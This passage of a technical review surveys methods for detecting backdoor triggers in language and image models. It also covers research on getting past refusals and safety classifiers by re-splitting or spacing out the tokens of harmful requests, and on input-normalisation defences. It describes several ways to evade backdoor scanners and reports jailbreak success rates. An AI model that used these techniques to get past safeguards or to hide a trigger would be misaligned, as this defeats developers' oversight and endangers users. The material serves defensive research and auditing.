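Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on other prompts. For fixed outputs, it scores the similarity of answers to different questions from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

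| Hidden behaviour | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| fixed sentence | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| insecure code | 5 of 6 | no result reported |

The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 models, which is encouraging, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is still 21%. It wasn't tested on clean models for insecure code, which matters in one case where it flagged a model because of a fragment of program code that doesn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as a kind of partial trigger, but it might also make a clean model write less secure code.

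The scanner missed five models trained to output a fixed hostile sentence. In two of them, the trigger was not among the recurring strings the scanner selected. In the other three, the scanner chose part of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger. The models had memorised that sentence too, and it probably influences their output strongly enough to score well.

Existing methods did worse than Microsoft's scanner in the same tests. The scanner detected all the backdoored Phi-4-mini models. BAIT, a method for reconstructing the hidden output rather than the trigger, detected 92% of them, and ICLScan, which requires the auditor to know the hidden behaviour, detected 33%. BAIT's running time also grows with vocabulary size, and it did not finish within 24 hours on gemma-3-270m, a very small model with a large vocabulary.

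The scanner's results may be optimistic because the test models were trained on many examples of the trigger. Half of the examples used to plant the backdoors contained it, about 1,300 for the fixed sentence. Lelle found that 24 examples can be enough for a working backdoor. A model might memorise so few examples less thoroughly, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test this.

The scanner also needs the right template. If someone trains a backdoor with one template and distributes the model with another, the scanner may start with the wrong tokens and extract less of the poisoned text. An auditor who has found a changed template should therefore run the scanner with both versions.

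### Reading trigger pieces from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that finds candidate trigger tokens without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the suspect model's base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of that base. The method scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's reaction to it. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens therefore needs 49,152 scores per part of the model, however many tokens the trigger has.

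The backdoor in these experiments makes the model agree with wrong answers that a user suggests. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests it is Quito, the model normally answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:".

To measure the reaction, the method subtracts the weights of a clean reference model from the suspect's weights. The result, Δ*W*, contains what the two models learned differently. The method then needs to know what each token looks like when it reaches a given layer, since earlier layers have already changed its embedding. It obtains this from the base model, by placing the token after five neutral sentence openings and averaging the internal states. For token *k* at layer *l*, call this average *x_l*[*k*]. The raw score is

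$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_l}\left\lVert \Delta W_l^M x_l[k]\right\rVert,$$

where 𝓜_*l* is a group of weight matrices that read the token's state at that layer. A large value means that the two models process this token differently there.

The raw score isn't enough, because some tokens react strongly to almost any fine-tuning. When the researcher ranked the vocabulary in this way for two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with the scores of the same token in pairs of clean models:

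$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

Here *μ* is the average over the clean pairs and *s* is their standard deviation. Suppose "the" scores 20 in the suspect and "ledger" scores 9. If "the" averages 19 over the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 2, its *z* is 0.5. If "ledger" averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, its *z* is 6, so it ranks far above "the". In a test on three backdoors, the method found a trigger token every time with this correction and never without it.

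The method takes each token's highest *z* over several early layers and returns the highest-scoring token that has at least three letters and no other characters. For "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger", one of the trigger's four tokens, first out of 49,152. It did equally well on all eight ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and all six in GPT-2-medium. The researcher fixed the scoring method before creating the triggers for these tests, so the method is less likely to fit only those examples.

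The choice of clean models can affect the result. In earlier tests with six other triggers, the method found a correct token for all six, whether the clean models had learned the same task or an unrelated one. With a "prefix-aware" reference, presumably a clean model trained on similar opening phrases, it succeeded for only four. For the other two, "Violet ledger:" and "Tundra beacon:", it returned "record" and "signal", which both came from decoys. These words are close in meaning to the correct ones, so they might still help an auditor guess the trigger.

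The same scores can also be used to decide whether a model has a backdoor. With a threshold based on clean models, the method flagged every backdoored model tested, but it also flagged two of six clean ones that had learned more slowly than usual. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. However, with only six clean models, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is still 39%.

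An attacker can weaken the method by leaving the early layers unchanged, and can defeat it by also hiding that they are unchanged. On SmolLM2, the method found a trigger token in six of eight models when the attacker left layers 0 to 5 unchanged, and in four of eight when the attacker left layers 0 to 12 unchanged. When the attacker added harmless-looking changes to layers 0 to 12, the method failed on all 16 models tested. Random noise worked for this and did not weaken the backdoor.

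An attacker can also train the model to keep the method's score for the trigger low. This defeated the method in all eight models tested, and the backdoor still activated every time. In each model, the trigger still ranked first at one particular place in the network, but another token had the highest score overall. Returning several candidates might solve this, but it could cause more false alarms.

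A high score shows that training left a trace of the token, but not that the backdoor works. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the activation rate at 97%, and the method found the trigger in one model whose backdoor no longer worked. The auditor still has to run the suspect model to confirm a candidate trigger, preferably in an isolated environment.

### A similar scan for image models

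*TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) also measures reactions to every token in the vocabulary, but in models that generate images from text. It checks LoRAs, small files of weight changes that users add to a base model. It inserts each token into four simple phrases and measures how strongly the LoRA's weight changes react in the part of the model that reads the text, the part that makes the image, or both. A scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds.

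In a test with 840 backdoored and 840 clean LoRAs, TokenScanner detected 96.6% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 11.0% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one LoRA in a hundred had a backdoor, about 92% of the flagged files would be clean. The scan is therefore more useful for choosing files to examine than for rejecting them automatically.

The highest-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 89.4% of the backdoored LoRAs, and at least one of the top five did in 99.4%. When a trigger had several tokens, Liu and Zhang counted a match with any one of them as a success. They also found that most of these tokens, and many others with similar embeddings, could activate the backdoor on their own.

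This spread to similar tokens can also make detection harder. TokenScanner flags a file as suspicious if a few tokens score much higher than the next group. With one password-like trigger, on models other than the main one, high scores spread to more than 900 neighbouring tokens, so the top few no longer stood out. Comparing much larger groups restored detection. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to try several group sizes, which could cause more false alarms.

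### What one recovered piece can tell an auditor

If the model responds to partial triggers, the auditor can put the recovered piece in front of ordinary prompts and see whether the hidden behaviour appears. Microsoft's scanner often succeeded this way. It recovered only the first half of the trigger in two Gemma models and only the end in one Llama model, but these fragments activated the backdoor in every test. In two other Llama models, the best candidate had little in common with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it also activated the backdoor in every test.

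The "ledger" example is harder because the decoys included "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", which the model learned to answer honestly. The word "ledger" alone would probably not activate the backdoor, but knowing it greatly shortens the search. If an auditor knows one token of a two-token trigger, the other could be any of 49,152 tokens, placed before or after it, which leaves 98,304 candidates instead of 2.4 billion.

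"Quartz ledger:" has four tokens, so even if an auditor knew one, trying all combinations of the other three would take too long. It would be better to try whole words, putting each of 50,000 common words in front of "ledger", with and without the final colon. At the rate assumed earlier, testing all 100,000 phrases would take under two minutes. This would find "Quartz" even though the tokeniser splits it in two, but it would fail if the missing part were a random string.

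A recovered piece can also be useful before the auditor knows the full trigger. In tests on six backdoors, deleting the token found by the weight-reading method from each prompt lowered the average activation rate from 100% to 5% without changing accuracy on other prompts. For comparison, further fine-tuning on clean data left the activation rate of similar backdoors at 99%. This drop from deleting the token suggests that these models needed that particular piece. However, the filter would also delete the token from legitimate prompts, which would be a problem for a word like "ledger" in an accounting program.

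### Backdoors that the checks would miss

The checks examine different parts of a model, so one can't replace another. Some entries in the table are inferred from how the methods work, because the researchers did not test every combination.

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Comparing tokeniser and template | Microsoft's scanner | Weight reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| swapped ids in the vocabulary | finds it | probably misses it | misses it |
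| instruction in the template | finds it | probably misses it | misses it |
| one edited row of the embedding table | misses it | probably misses it | misses it |
| fine-tuning on many poisoned examples | misses it | usually finds it | usually finds it in small models |
| fine-tuning that keeps the trigger's score low | misses it | untested | misses it |

Microsoft's scanner misses embedding poisoning because the attack involves no poisoned training examples for the model to memorise. The weight-reading method doesn't examine the embedding table, so it misses the attack too. If the rest of the model is identical to the original, comparing the two embedding tables row by row will reveal the edited token. After ordinary fine-tuning, many rows may differ, so the auditor has to look for unusually large changes instead.

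Microsoft's scanner may also miss some kinds of hidden behaviour. It tests for fixed sentences and insecure code, but a trigger that makes a model recommend one company's products might change the answers too subtly for either test. The weight-reading method doesn't depend on what the backdoor does, but its experiments covered only backdoors that make a model agree with wrong answers, in models of at most half a billion parameters. Its output rule also ignores triggers made entirely of digits, punctuation or very short words.

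Training a model on decoys could make all these searches harder. If the model responds only to the exact trigger, a scanner must recover the whole phrase before the final test shows anything unusual. Bullwinkel and colleagues name this as a way to evade their scanner. A trigger that depends on context, such as a writing style, may have no fixed string to recover.

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in an audit. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that someone who constructs the weights of certain simple networks directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't cover backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples. For these, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites Kaneko's argument that if ordinary training can teach a model to recognise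 a trigger, an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct what it recognises.

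## Why refusals can fail when a request is split differently

A refusal can fail even when nobody has planted a backdoor or tampered with the tokeniser. Geh and colleagues argue that safety training ties refusals mainly to canonical segmentations because of its small scale. Pre-training covers so much text that a model learns to understand many words even when they are split into unfamiliar tokens. Safety training uses far fewer examples, so refusals may not carry over to other segmentations as well as understanding does. If so, some segmentations of a harmful request will differ enough from the canonical one to avoid a refusal while still being understood by the model.

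### How well models understand re-split words

Learning how its tokens are spelt helps a model process even ordinary text. For example, GPT-2's tokeniser has one token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". The two words share no token, so knowing the spelling helps the model connect them. This fits the evidence that early layers rebuild words from their pieces. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) credits the same ability for models' tolerance of text split into single characters.

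Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two small tests with words split into unusual tokens. In the first, the model had to repeat a word and correct any typing errors. It succeeded 92% of the time, and the version without instruction tuning did almost as well. In the second, the model had to tell a misspelt word from the same word spelt correctly but split unusually. It was right 56% of the time, little better than guessing. This supports the researchers' view that models treat unusual tokens as misspellings, so a re-split request may look to the model much like a badly typed one.

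Splitting text into different tokens harms understanding more in some languages and models than in others. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* compares scores on six kinds of test in 27 languages. With random segmentations, scores fell by an average of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Llama's scores fell by 41% when the text was split into single characters. Scores in English fell comparatively little. The tests didn't involve refusals, so it is unclear how a model would respond to a harmful request split differently in, say, Portuguese. It might be less likely to refuse, but its answer might also be less useful because it understands less of the question.

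### The same request in other tokens

Geh and colleagues tested refusals by changing how harmful requests were split into tokens while keeping the text the same. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that gives 0 for a refusal or a useless answer and up to 1 for a specific, relevant one. A test that only looks for refusals would count an answer as a successful attack even if the model was confused and said nothing harmful.

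They began with one request. At each distance from the canonical segmentation, they drew 16 random segmentations and generated 32 answers to each. The canonical segmentation tended to score lowest. In Llama 3, scores rose with distance and then fell, as one would expect if the refusal weakens before the model's understanding does. In OLMo 2, scores seemed to keep rising, perhaps because that model retains the meaning better. Testing one request isn't enough to establish how common either pattern is.

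The larger experiment used 665 requests from three collections. For each request, an automatic search chose a segmentation that made the model likely to begin with a cooperative answer. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores for the canonical and chosen segmentations.

| Model | AdvBench (520 requests) | Malicious (100) | Masterkey (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 → 0.275 | 0.176 → 0.517 | 0.272 → 0.451 |
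| Gemma 2 | 0.020 → 0.150 | 0.042 → 0.104 | 0.219 → 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 → 0.214 | 0.036 → 0.238 | 0.231 → 0.370 |

Every score rose. The scores are averages that also count partly useful answers, so a score of 0.275 doesn't mean that 27.5% of the attacks succeeded. Geh and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers. On AdvBench, the share of answers it put in the most harmful category rose from 1.1% to 23.7% for Llama 3, from 0.6% to 6.1% for Gemma 2 and from 0.3% to 10.8% for OLMo 2.

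The comparison is between one canonical segmentation and one chosen because it worked, so it shows what an attacker can achieve. Only the experiment with a single request gives evidence of how often a random segmentation gets past a refusal.

Geh and colleagues also tried three attacks that add to or rewrite the text. On AdvBench, the best of these scored 0.073 against Llama 3, while changing the tokens scored 0.275. Against Gemma 2, the best text attack scored higher, at 0.429 compared with 0.150 for changing the tokens. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's safety training included known text attacks. That would fit their explanation, because such examples would teach the model to refuse more kinds of text, but still only in canonical tokens.

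Prompt injection also succeeded more often when the attacker's instruction was split into non-canonical tokens than when it was in canonical ones, across 440 combinations of request, instruction and target. The instruction told the model to print something offensive, and was added to a harmless user request that kept its canonical tokens.

### Separate safety classifiers

Besides relying on the model's refusals, many services run a classifier, a separate model that labels each request as safe or unsafe. Geh and colleagues gave two classifiers the segmentations they had already chosen for the chat models. The table shows how many harmful requests each classifier labelled as safe.

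| Collection | LlamaGuard, canonical | LlamaGuard, alternative | ShieldGemma, canonical | ShieldGemma, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.3% | 16.2% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Malicious | 9.0% | 16.0% | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| Masterkey | 33.3% | 55.6% | 80.0% | 86.7% |

ShieldGemma missed most of the requests anyway, so LlamaGuard's results are more informative. They are also better evidence in one respect than the chat models' results, because nobody chose these segmentations to deceive a classifier. They aren't fully independent, though, since LlamaGuard is a fine-tuned Llama model and shares Llama 3's tokeniser.

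A further test measured the probability LlamaGuard gave to "unsafe" for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions. Splitting the questions into different tokens lowered the average for harmful questions from 0.91 to 0.84 and barely changed it for harmless ones, from 0.02 to 0.03. The three text attacks raised the average for harmless questions much more, to between 0.38 and 0.95. LlamaGuard seems to have learned to treat the marks of a known attack as suspicious, but not to treat unusual tokens that way.

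Classifiers can also fail when the text itself changes. TokenBreak, an attack published in June 2025, slightly alters words so that some classifiers receive different tokens and miss content that a person or a language model can still understand.

### Who can choose the tokens

Geh and colleagues' attack requires control over the token ids, which users don't have when a service accepts only text. Their method of choosing a segmentation also requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

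People who run an open model on their own machines can choose how a request is split into tokens, but they can also weaken the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, as the experiments with "Sure" showed. An unusual segmentation therefore gives them little that they couldn't get otherwise. The risk is more serious for a hosted service that accepts lists of token ids, because its users can't change the weights and the operator may be relying on the refusals.

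### Inserted spaces and the logit gap

Anyone who can type a prompt can put a space inside a word. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) measured how this affects refusals in five open models with four to eight billion parameters. A space is convenient to study because it keeps every letter but prevents merges across it. In the toy tokeniser, "re dfox" becomes re, ␣, d, fox, so neither "redfox" nor "red" appears as a token.

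Their main measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. The *logit gap* compares two groups of tokens at the first position of the answer:

$$G=\max_{r\in R} z(r)-\max_{a\in A} z(a).$$

Here *z* is the logit, *R* contains tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and *A* contains tokens that often begin a helpful answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". The strongest refusal token is e^*G* times as likely as the strongest compliance token. If "Sorry" has a logit of 14 and "Sure" has 11, *G* is 3 and "Sorry" is about 20 times as likely. If an inserted space changes the logits to 10 and 12, *G* is −2 and "Sure" is about 7 times as likely.

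Li and colleagues took 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and counted a request as refused if its gap was positive. They then inserted spaces at positions chosen to lower the gap. In one case, eight spaces lowered Qwen-3-4B's gap from 23 to −5. For four of the models, they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the answers given after the gap turned negative.

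| Model | Positive gap at first | Gap reversed | Reversals with a harmful or partly harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 of 50 | 100% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 50 of 50 | 92% | 65% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 49 of 50 | 86% | 29% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49 of 50 | 84% | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 of 50 | 80% | 56% |

The reversal rates of 80% to 100% apply only to spaces placed at chosen positions. When spaces were placed at random in Qwen-3-4B, the one model tested this way, the gap reversed in only 29% of cases. Random capitals reversed it in 41% of cases, replacing letters with digits in 65%, and scrambling letters in 88%, about as often as the carefully placed spaces.

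### From a reversed gap to a harmful answer

Across the four judged models, the judge rated 18% of the reversals as fully harmful and 30% as partly harmful, or 48% in total. In the other 52%, the answer began without a refusal but did no harm. The judge had only one label for these cases, which could include a model that began politely and then refused, gave only general information, or mistakenly answered a different request.

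A harmless answer from a model that misunderstood the request isn't a safety success in the same sense as a refusal from one that understood it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, which also replaced letters with digits, Qwen-3-4B called the request unclear and suggested that it contained a typing error. That answer was harmless, but it is little evidence of what the model would do with a more legible version.

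The 48% also lacks a baseline. A positive gap doesn't guarantee a refusal, partly because "I" counts as a refusal token but can also begin "I can help". All 50 requests had a positive gap in Mistral, yet in another of the paper's tests, Mistral answered 48% of 200 unaltered HarmBench requests. Gemma answered about 29%, and Llama and Qwen-3-4B about 10% each. The average across the models, weighted by each one's number of reversals, is about a quarter. This isn't an exact baseline, because not every answer without a refusal is harmful, but some of the harm after a reversal would probably have occurred with the original request too. The increase after a reversal is clearest in Llama.

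Still, the gap helps predict refusals. Li and colleagues compared it with the actual answers to 100 requests in each of four models. The models refused none of the requests with a negative gap and 94% of those with a gap above 20. A randomly chosen refused request has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one 84% of the time. This figure is 98% for Llama but only 66% for Qwen-2.5, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

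The judgements are uncertain. The judge read only the first 300 characters of each answer, so it could miss a refusal or harmful details that came later. In a separate check, three language models judged the same answers from Llama. Their estimates of how often attacks succeeded differed by up to 18 percentage points, though they ranked the versions of Llama in nearly the same order.

### What the controls rule out

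Li and colleagues argue that the spaces break up the words on which the refusal depends. To test whether any change of tokens would disturb the model, they replaced single letters at every position in the requests, about 520,000 times across four models. Every replacement changed the tokens, but only 13% to 25% moved the gap by more than one point. The sensitive positions were mostly in words that another model had independently marked as relevant to safety. The effect of a token change therefore depends on where in the request it occurs.

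Another control used Unicode characters that add tokens to the request without splitting the important words. In Qwen-3-4B, these characters changed the gap by an average of 0.48, compared with 1.07 for inserted spaces. This supports the explanation, but the result comes from one model, and special characters differ from spaces in more ways than whether they split words.

Li and colleagues then altered only one word in each of 200 requests, either a safety-related word or a neutral one. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of 200 altered versions produced an answer without a typical refusal phrase.

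| Model | Safety-related word altered | Neutral word altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 83% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 13% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 34% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 30% | 12% |

Altering the safety-related word worked better in all six models. But this measure also counts answers from a model that misinterprets the request, and garbling the most important word can easily cause that. When Gemini judged whether the answers were harmful, the advantage remained in only four models, disappearing in Mistral and reversing slightly in Qwen-2.5-72B. Misinterpretation may therefore explain part of the difference.

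The evidence that models understand the altered words is also modest. Li and colleagues asked each of the five smaller models to identify 20 safety-related words with spaces inside them, and the models got between 30% and 60% right. These figures may underestimate how well the models understand a full request, which gives more context than a single word, and they are imprecise because the test used only 20 words. The 92% in Zheng and colleagues' test suggests that the model has less trouble when the letters stay together, although that test asked it to repeat words, which is easier than explaining them.

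An inserted space changes the text as well as the tokens, and Li and colleagues didn't run the direct control of feeding the model the same pieces without the space. Geh and colleagues' experiment fills part of this gap because it weakened refusals without changing the text, though it used different models and requests.

### What safety training adds

Another possible explanation is that the model rarely saw certain fragments in pre-training, so they may carry only a weak meaning and produce a weak refusal signal. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring the gap in three base models, which have had no safety training, and in the chat models built from them. On the original requests, the average gap was 1.6 to 2.6 in the base models and 9.0 to 15.7 in the chat models.

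Later training thus creates most of the refusal signal. Li and colleagues also conclude that rare fragments can't cause the signal to collapse, but their comparison doesn't show this, because they gave the base models only unaltered requests. If pre-training leaves a model with an imprecise representation of a fragmented word, a refusal that depends on that word could weaken even though the model learned to refuse later. Both explanations may be partly right.

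The researchers also tried to find where in the model the refusal is lost. They first calculated how much each layer contributes to the gap on unaltered requests. Most layers push the model towards compliance, and a few in roughly the last 30% of the network push harder towards refusal. These contributions add up to only 65% to 87% of the gap, because the calculation ignores how layers affect each other.

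The paper next applies activation patching, the method that traced the Gaperon trigger, to pairs of original and altered requests. Its abstract reports that this also points to the last 30% of layers, but most of the measurements don't support this. The layer with the largest effect was 19 of 36 in Qwen-3-4B, 14 of 32 in Llama and 9 of 32 in Mistral, and only Gemma's was at the end. With 20 requests per model, the margins of error are about as large as many of the effects. A possible explanation for both results is that the last layers produce the refusal, but the altered words disrupt the information before it reaches them.

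Some of the appendix figures are hard to reconcile with the method the paper describes. Copying the state at the position where the answer begins should restore nearly the whole gap when done late in the network, because few layers remain to undo it. In Llama, however, copying in layers 25 to 28 restored about 4% of the gap, while copying in the first four layers restored all of it. That pattern would make sense if the researchers had copied the states of the request's tokens, whose information has already moved to other positions by the later layers. Until this is resolved, the layer evidence adds little to the case.

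### What the safety datasets can show

If refusals fail because safety training never covered broken-up words, such words should be missing from the training data. Li and colleagues searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) for digits in place of letters, inserted spaces and irregular capitals. They found no prompts deliberately disguised in these ways.

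For disguises that the search always recognises, this puts the true share below about 0.01% with 95% confidence, if the examples are a random sample. The search is less reliable when only a few spaces are inserted. In a test with artificial examples, it found all of those with ten spaces, 53% with six and 30% with three. Li and colleagues argue that attacks which reliably reverse the gap use at least ten spaces, but eight were enough in their example with Qwen-3-4B.

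The search also did not cover ordinary typing errors, which break up words too. Long technical names usually take several tokens even when spelt correctly, and safety training must often have taught models to refuse requests that contain them. So even if the public data lacks deliberate disguises, it may still contain fragmented words. A more plausible claim is that models have learned to refuse requests containing the fragments that occur in normal writing, but not those containing the unusual fragments an attacker can produce.

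The researchers also couldn't inspect the data that trained these five models, and public datasets may differ from it. A developer may have added disguised requests found in attacks, or varied the tokens during training. For example, Zheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek randomly split some combined punctuation tokens when training its V3 model, though it did so to handle prompts that end partway through a token.

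Training a model on the missing examples is a more direct test than searching for them. When Li and colleagues did this, three of the five models resisted the altered requests better, but mainly by refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. The lack of such examples therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for the light form of fine-tuning they used.

### Larger models and models that reason first

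Geh and colleagues tested small models, and so did Li and colleagues, except for Qwen-2.5-72B. Li and colleagues used that model only in the test with one altered word, where the judged harm didn't follow the expected pattern. Neither paper tests the largest commercial models, so their percentages can't be applied directly to the frontier models of 2026. A larger model may understand fragmented words better, which could help it to recognise a harmful request but also to answer one.

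The logit gap at the first token measures an immediate decision, but many current models write out their reasoning before they answer and can work out what the request says before they decide. In Li and colleagues' test of Qwen-3-4B on 200 altered requests, attacks succeeded on 5.5% without reasoning and on 1.5% with it. The model often spelled the disguised word correctly in its reasoning and then decided to refuse. This fits the view that the model can understand the request but doesn't always use that understanding when it has to answer at once.

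Reasoning before answering didn't help every model. Mistral and Llama don't reason by default, so the researchers instructed them to analyse each of 50 altered requests before answering. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 36% to 62%, but Llama's fell from 70% to 64%.

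## Defending by normalising or re-splitting the input

A defence against re-split requests tries to give the model the tokens it saw in safety training, while a defence against a hidden trigger tries to keep the model from receiving the tokens the attacker used in training. The same change to the input can therefore help with one problem and make the other worse. The right defence also depends on whether the attacker can supply token ids, edit the text or alter the tokeniser.

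### Accepting only text, or encoding it again

If a service accepts only text, its own tokeniser chooses the segmentation, and users can't send red + fox in place of redfox. A service that has to accept ids can get the same effect by decoding each list to text and encoding it again. If a user submits the token sequence *v*, the model receives

$$h(g(v)),$$

where *g* is the decoding function and *h* the tokeniser. All ten segmentations of "redfox" decode to the same six letters, so all ten become the single token redfox. This removes the alternative segmentations on which the attack by Geh and colleagues depends.

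Some vocabularies have several ids for one string, which complicates this defence. In Gemma 2, for example, ids 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". Geh and colleagues count 8,381 such conflicting pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

These figures count pairs of tokens, and a group of *k* tokens that share a string forms *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. A single group of 787 tokens would form 309,291 pairs, nearly Llama 3's total. Llama 3 must have some large groups, because its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens could form only about 64,000 pairs if no token belonged to more than one. Many of these tokens are probably fragments of multi-byte characters, which software often shows as the same replacement symbol when it decodes them one at a time.

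Re-encoding removes alternative segmentations even when two ids share a string, because the result depends only on the decoded text. Geh and colleagues write that it solves the problem completely only if there are no such duplicates, but all that duplicates cause is a loss of information. A list containing one id for "q" may come back with the other, which matters to a researcher who needs the exact ids. Re-encoding would also disable a trigger trained on an id that the tokeniser never produces from text.

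The service should decode the whole list of tokens at once to restore characters split across tokens. It should re-encode each message before applying the chat template, because decoding a finished prompt would turn its special tokens back into their written names. Re-encoding can also change the tokens in the model's own earlier answers, because the model doesn't always produce the canonical segmentation.

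Accepting only text also causes problems for users who need direct access to tokens for fine-tuning or computing embeddings. Neither measure protects an open model, because anyone who runs the model can skip both.

Re-encoding also has no effect on the other two kinds of change. "Redfox" still becomes R, e, d, fox, and if someone has swapped two ids in the vocabulary file, encoding the text again applies the same swap. A trigger typed normally is already in its canonical form, so re-encoding leaves it unchanged. This helps a developer with a deliberate control mode, because every copy of the phrase reaches the model as the same ids if the surrounding text is the same.

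### Undoing edits to the text

The operator can try to counter edited text by restoring the original spelling before tokenisation. Li and colleagues tested this on requests whose logit gap had turned negative after an alteration. The table shows how often normalising the text brought the refusal signal back.

| Model | Digits for letters | Irregular capitals | Inserted spaces | Several at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
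| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 80% | 33% | 45% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 77% | 75% | 0% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60% | 80% | 0% | 44% |

Llama's results for digits and for spaces, and Gemma's for spaces, mean very little because each comes from three requests at most. In the remaining models, the difference between spaces and the other alterations is still clear. It arises because a fixed rule can turn "r3dfox" or "rEdFoX" back into "redfox" but can't distinguish an inserted space from a real one. Deleting every space would join all the words, and even checking a dictionary wouldn't show whether "now here" should be "nowhere".

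The rules also damage ordinary text. Lower-casing turns "US" into "us", and replacing digits with letters would ruin prices, dates and program code. Li and colleagues don't report how normalising affected harmless prompts. An operator could avoid most of the damage by giving the normalised copy only to a safety classifier and the original to the model, but the model's own refusals would be as weak as before.

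A defender can also change the tokeniser so that misspelt words produce more familiar tokens. *LiteToken*, by Sun and colleagues, does this without retraining the model. It removes certain leftover tokens from use. When one appears in a text, the tokeniser splits it into its parts, then merges them again without forming the removed token. In Qwen's tokeniser, for example, "corruptions" normally becomes cor + ruptions. Without the leftover token "ruptions", it becomes corruption + s.

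Sun and colleagues report that the method makes models more robust to typing errors. It could also break a developer's own control phrase if the phrase contains a removed token. The method merges pieces again only in the input. Merging them while the model writes could change earlier tokens and invalidate the stored calculations that make generation fast.

### Splitting the input at random

A defender who does not know the trigger can split ordinary text into unusual tokens. The usual technique is BPE-dropout, which skips some merges at random so that the same word can be split in different ways. Ivan Provilkov and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for training translation models. In 2023 Neel Jain and colleagues proposed applying it to the prompts of chat models, and called this *retokenisation*. They aimed it at attack strings optimised by a search program, on the theory that such strings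 depend on their exact tokens.

How often a trigger survives depends on its length. A token of *n* letters takes *n* − 1 merges to build. In a simplified version that considers each merge once and skips it with probability *p*, the token stays whole with probability

$$(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

The trigger "redfox", which takes five merges, has a 59% chance of staying intact if the tokeniser skips 10% of merges and a 3% chance if it skips half. Light splitting therefore often leaves a short trigger intact, while heavy splitting also breaks most of the other long words in the prompt. The tests by Zheng and colleagues showed that some models tolerate this much better than others.

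A one-character trigger, such as the vertical bar that activated the small Gemma model, needs no merges, so re-splitting can't break it up. Splitting a longer trigger may also fail to stop the behaviour if the model rebuilds the word from its pieces. Re-splitting should work best when the behaviour depends on a single token id, as in embedding poisoning.

Random splitting can also weaken refusals. Geh and colleagues tested a single harmful request and found that random segmentations tended to produce more harmful answers than the canonical one. A service that re-splits every prompt could therefore help an attacker. Geh and colleagues also note that existing retokenisation defences were not designed for attacks on tokenisation itself.

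### Voting over several noisy copies

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to make random changes safer by taking a vote. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. Suppose the model refuses each of ten copies independently with probability *r*. The probability that it refuses at least six is

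$$\sum_{j=6}^{10}\binom{10}{j}r^j(1-r)^{10-j}.$$

If *r* is 0.8, this gives 97%, but if the noise lowers *r* to 0.4, it gives only 17%. The vote thus strengthens whichever decision is more likely on the noisy copies, even when the noise has changed that decision from a refusal to an answer.

Li and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt, changing 10% of the characters in each copy. They ran it only on requests that the model refused in their original form.

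| Model | Originally refused, of 200 | Attack success among these | Attack success over all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 180 | 5.6% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 104 | 20.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 168 | 5.4% | 20.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 179 | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 143 | 16.8% | 40.5% |

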